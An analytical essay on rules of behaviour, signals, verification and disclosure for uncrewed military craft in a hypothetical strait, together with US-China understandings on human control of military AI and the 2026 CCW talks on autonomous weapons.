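|---|---|---|---|
| Standard signals and radio frequencies | One side's software misreads a warning or manoeuvre | Announce a turn, then attack | Yes, against the radar track |
| A signal for loss of control | A takes a fault for an attack | Use it to excuse a real attack | Only later, from records and wreckage |
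| Zones where uncrewed craft carry no weapons | Armed drones look like camera drones | Hide a warhead | Partly, by inspection |
| No blinding of sensors or interference with control links | Jamming cuts off the person who could call off an attack | Jam from a fishing boat | Often, by locating the transmitter |
| No nuclear weapons aboard | A destroys a cheap drone that turns out to be part of B's nuclear force | Carry one secretly | No |

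**Signals.** A standard warning message would replace the radar warnings from A's boats, which could trigger an attack by B's drones. Both sides would program their machines to recognise the message and acknowledge it, much as the Ukrainian surrender drone does by moving up and down. The messages need authentication, or a third party could forge them. A should give more weight to what a drone does than to what it transmits, since B can program a drone to transmit that it is turning and then keep approaching.

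**Loss of control.** Under the collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, so that others keep clear. Shugart suggests a way to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue", meaning its owner no longer effectively controls it. If one of B's armed drones lost its position and headed for A's harbour while giving this signal, A would shoot it down and neither government would have to treat the episode as an attack.

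A signal that a drone has lost control should never protect that drone, because B could then send it from every attacking drone. If A shoots anyway, B gains only an excuse from a false signal, and A can count how often B uses it. If B's drones lose control once a month on average, five or more signals in one month would occur by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time. A would then have reason to suspect cheating, although one bad software update could also affect several drones at once.

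Some faults would prevent the drone from sending the signal. A drone with corrupted position data cannot detect that it has strayed, so B's officers would have to send the warning from shore. They might hesitate, because the warning would reveal to A the location of a drone containing military secrets. Under the 2014 US-Chinese memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent. Extending that rule to drones would give B's officers less reason to withhold the warning.

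**Unarmed zones.** Shugart thinks the United States and China are unlikely to agree on permanent zones, so he suggests that either or both could announce zones when tensions rise. In the strait, a zone could reach 3 kilometres on each side of the boundary. An armed drone waiting outside the zone would need a minute to reach the boundary. A could treat the drones inside as unarmed unless it learned otherwise.

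Inspections would catch large-scale cheating but could easily miss a single weapon. If B had secretly armed 10 of its 100 drones, inspectors who checked 20 at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If B had armed only one, they would have a 20 percent chance of finding it. Even an unarmed drone can ram a boat. A would also probably refuse a zone whenever it had to escort a troopship through the strait.

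**Nuclear weapons.** The nuclear ban would be the only one of these measures that neither side could suspend. But CNAS lists it among the hard-to-verify measures, and the Pentagon's policy is not to discuss whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons. Compliance would depend mostly on self-interest, since few governments want to lose a nuclear weapon along with a drone. Russia is an exception, because it has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

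### Why adopting the rules alone can pay

CNAS tested several versions of the rules, ranging from an American declaration to a detailed agreement with China, in a tabletop exercise with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both American and Chinese forces had deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected them, or accepted them and then broke them.

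Shugart gives several reasons. The United States would probably program its machines to behave this way anyway, so it would give up little. A public declaration would put pressure on China. And there is less confusion when only one side's machines behave predictably than when neither side's do.

An example illustrates the last reason. Suppose A's machines do something confusing in 2 percent of encounters, B's independently do so in 2 percent, and either is enough to cause an incident. About 4 percent of encounters then lead to an incident. If A alone adopts the rules and reduces its own rate to 0.5 percent, the total falls to about 2.5 percent. If B does the same, the total falls to about 1 percent. A therefore gets half of the possible benefit even if B does not adopt the rules.

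This calculation leaves out the risk that B will exploit A's declared rules. If A declares that its boats always give way to avoid a collision, B can push them out of the channel by steering at them. A could reduce this risk by having a boat alert an officer whenever the same craft forces it aside twice. The CNAS proposal also lets the United States suspend its declaration at any time, but that option makes the declaration less reassuring in a crisis, when B most needs to believe it.

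The exercise is modest evidence for the rules, because Shugart, who proposed them, convened it, and expert approval does not measure how many incidents they would prevent. Shugart also writes that the rules may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, because both governments may want to use uncrewed craft for risky moves that stop short of killing anyone. The subject has had little attention. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in a CNAS workshop, which included a scenario exercise, believed the group had spent more hours on such measures for uncrewed systems that day than everyone combined had spent before.

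### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They argue that all countries have an interest in preventing unintended war, and that standards for sharing information and giving notice about military AI could make such a war less likely, though they do not think confidence-building measures will solve every problem.

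In the strait, such an agreement could combine written rules of behaviour with a direct line between the two naval headquarters and regular meetings to compare records. At the meetings, the two sides could discover dangerous interactions between their software that neither can find on its own test range, without having to show each other any code. If A's officers complained that one of B's drones had fired after a routine radar warning from A, B's officers could ask A to stop using that kind of warning.

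B could edit its records or claim that a deliberate attack was caused by a fault. A could use its own sensor records of the encounter to check B's account of where each craft was and what it transmitted, but not B's explanation of why the drone fired.

An agreement for machines would also need more precise wording than the 1972 agreement, which relies on captains to judge whether a manoeuvre is hazardous. Programmers would need specific distances and speeds. Software will apply these agreed limits more consistently than captains do, partly because some captains welcome confrontation. But if the limits are wrong for rough seas or a crowded channel, every boat will make the same error.

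### Autonomy looks the same from outside

CNAS advises governments to base agreements on what they can observe. They can observe a craft's position, speed, lights, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons, but not whether a person is controlling it or when its software would fire in an emergency. They may not even know which state owns it, since manufacturers sell the same drone to several countries.

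Autonomy is mostly software, so B can turn a remotely piloted boat into an autonomous one by changing a setting, without altering the hull, antennas or weapons. If A and B banned autonomous boats from the strait, B could keep its boats there, switch on their autonomous mode and deny it.

Watching the boats can sometimes show that a machine is making the decisions, but it can't confirm that a person is. If a drone answers an unexpected warning within a tenth of a second, no person made that decision. If it takes five seconds, there may be a pilot, or B may have programmed a delay. A drone that receives no radio signals and trails no cable has no pilot, but a drone exchanging radio signals with the shore may still choose its own targets.

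A light or radio code that marks autonomous mode would help A's crews only if B used it honestly. If the crews kept farther away from craft that showed the mark, B would gain by putting it on all its craft, and the mark would become as uninformative as any other that impostors can copy.

Instead of disclosing its code, B could give a neutral country a hash of the drone's software before each patrol. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. After a clash, B could show the file to neutral examiners, who could use the hash to confirm that B had not changed it since the patrol began. This would not prove that the drone was running that file, but it would make it harder for B to invent a malfunction afterwards. This evidence could help A's government decide whether to retaliate, though it would come far too late to help a patrol boat decide whether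 to shoot.

China's attitude to verification is another obstacle. According to CNAS, Chinese experts tend to think inspections favour the stronger side, and China usually wants trust before verification, while Western governments hope verification will create trust. Rules that each navy can check with its own radar avoid much of this dispute.

### What can be disclosed safely

Each side should keep a rule secret if a rival could use it to get past the machine, and consider publishing it if the rival's knowledge would make an encounter safer for both. Rules for behaviour near borders are good candidates for publication. Suppose B announces that its drones turn back 500 metres before the boundary unless an officer orders them across. Its rival, A, then knows that any of B's drones on A's side of the boundary is either faulty or there on orders, and B has revealed nothing about how its drones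 recognise targets.

B could also publish part of its firing rule by promising never to fire first on anything beyond 1,500 metres, while keeping secret the exact distance at which it fires. In the earlier example, uncertainty about that distance already keeps A's boats 1,500 metres away, so B would lose nothing, and fishing crews would learn where they are safe.

Promises about how drones respond to warnings need more care. If B announces that its drones always turn away when they receive the standard warning, A could broadcast the warning all day to clear them from the strait. B could instead limit the promise to drones within 2 kilometres of one of A's vessels. A could then test the promise by sending warnings to drones within that range. If the drones turned away after each of 300 warnings, A could be 95 percent confident that they ignore less than about 1 percent of such warnings.

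That count would restart with each software update, so B could also promise to announce any update that affects its published behaviour. B might break this promise, but A could find out by continuing to send warnings. Both sides should keep secret the confidence score at which their machines fire and the number of missiles the machines may use without approval, because a rival could exploit either.

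### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover conventional weapons, so it would not apply to the machines in the strait.

In September 2026 the two governments went a little further, agreeing to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A working channel could help after an accident like the loss-of-control case. But China has often refused to use military links when relations were bad. CNAS writes that China seems to treat them as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, while Washington regards them as most useful in a crisis.

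In November 2026, President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented an understanding on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements. According to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), Bessent said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI", the administration's term for superintelligence or advanced AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

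A's patrol boats could not fire by themselves under jamming if people must take part in every military decision, but they could if the limit applies only to major actions, because sinking a drone is a minor action until the other side responds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Each side would also have to trust the other to keep people involved, because a rival cannot observe whether they are.

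### The UN talks

The main multilateral talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Supporters of a binding treaty argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the supporters at the November 2026 review conference. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October.

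The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that existing law governs these weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. Turkey also opposes a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said in the talks that references to human control should not require constant, direct control of a weapon.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was cut back during the last night. In the draft at about 2 a.m., states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30. States will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and decide at the end whether it should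 be binding.

Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, calls the outcome of the Geneva talks a non-committal process in which Russia and the United States each keep a veto. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calls the outcome a significant step forward. The new mandate commits states to drafting a text, but Russia or the United States can block that text in 2028.

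GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the expert group had provisionally agreed on by 18 December 2025, deals with what each state does with its own weapons. It contains no rules on how one side's autonomous weapons should behave toward another's, and nothing on signals or markings.

Some of its provisions would still reduce the risk of a flash war. Under them, states should limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates and how many attacks it can make by itself. The limit on attacks resembles the limit of ten missiles without a person's approval. States should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should deactivate itself. Another provision bans autonomous weapons whose users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law of war requires. A could hardly anticipate all the effects of firing on a drone with secret decision rules. But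 governments would probably read the provision as protecting civilians from the weapon itself, not as covering a rival's automatic reply.

The expert group weakened the text in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final version also covers only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. A and B are not yet at war, so a text with that scope would have little bearing on encounters that might start a war.

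The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A fishing boat with a hidden launcher is a military target only because of how B uses it. Under the second rule, A's boats could not attack it unless a person made the decision. The rule would protect real fishing crews from A's software but also give B another reason to put launchers on fishing boats.
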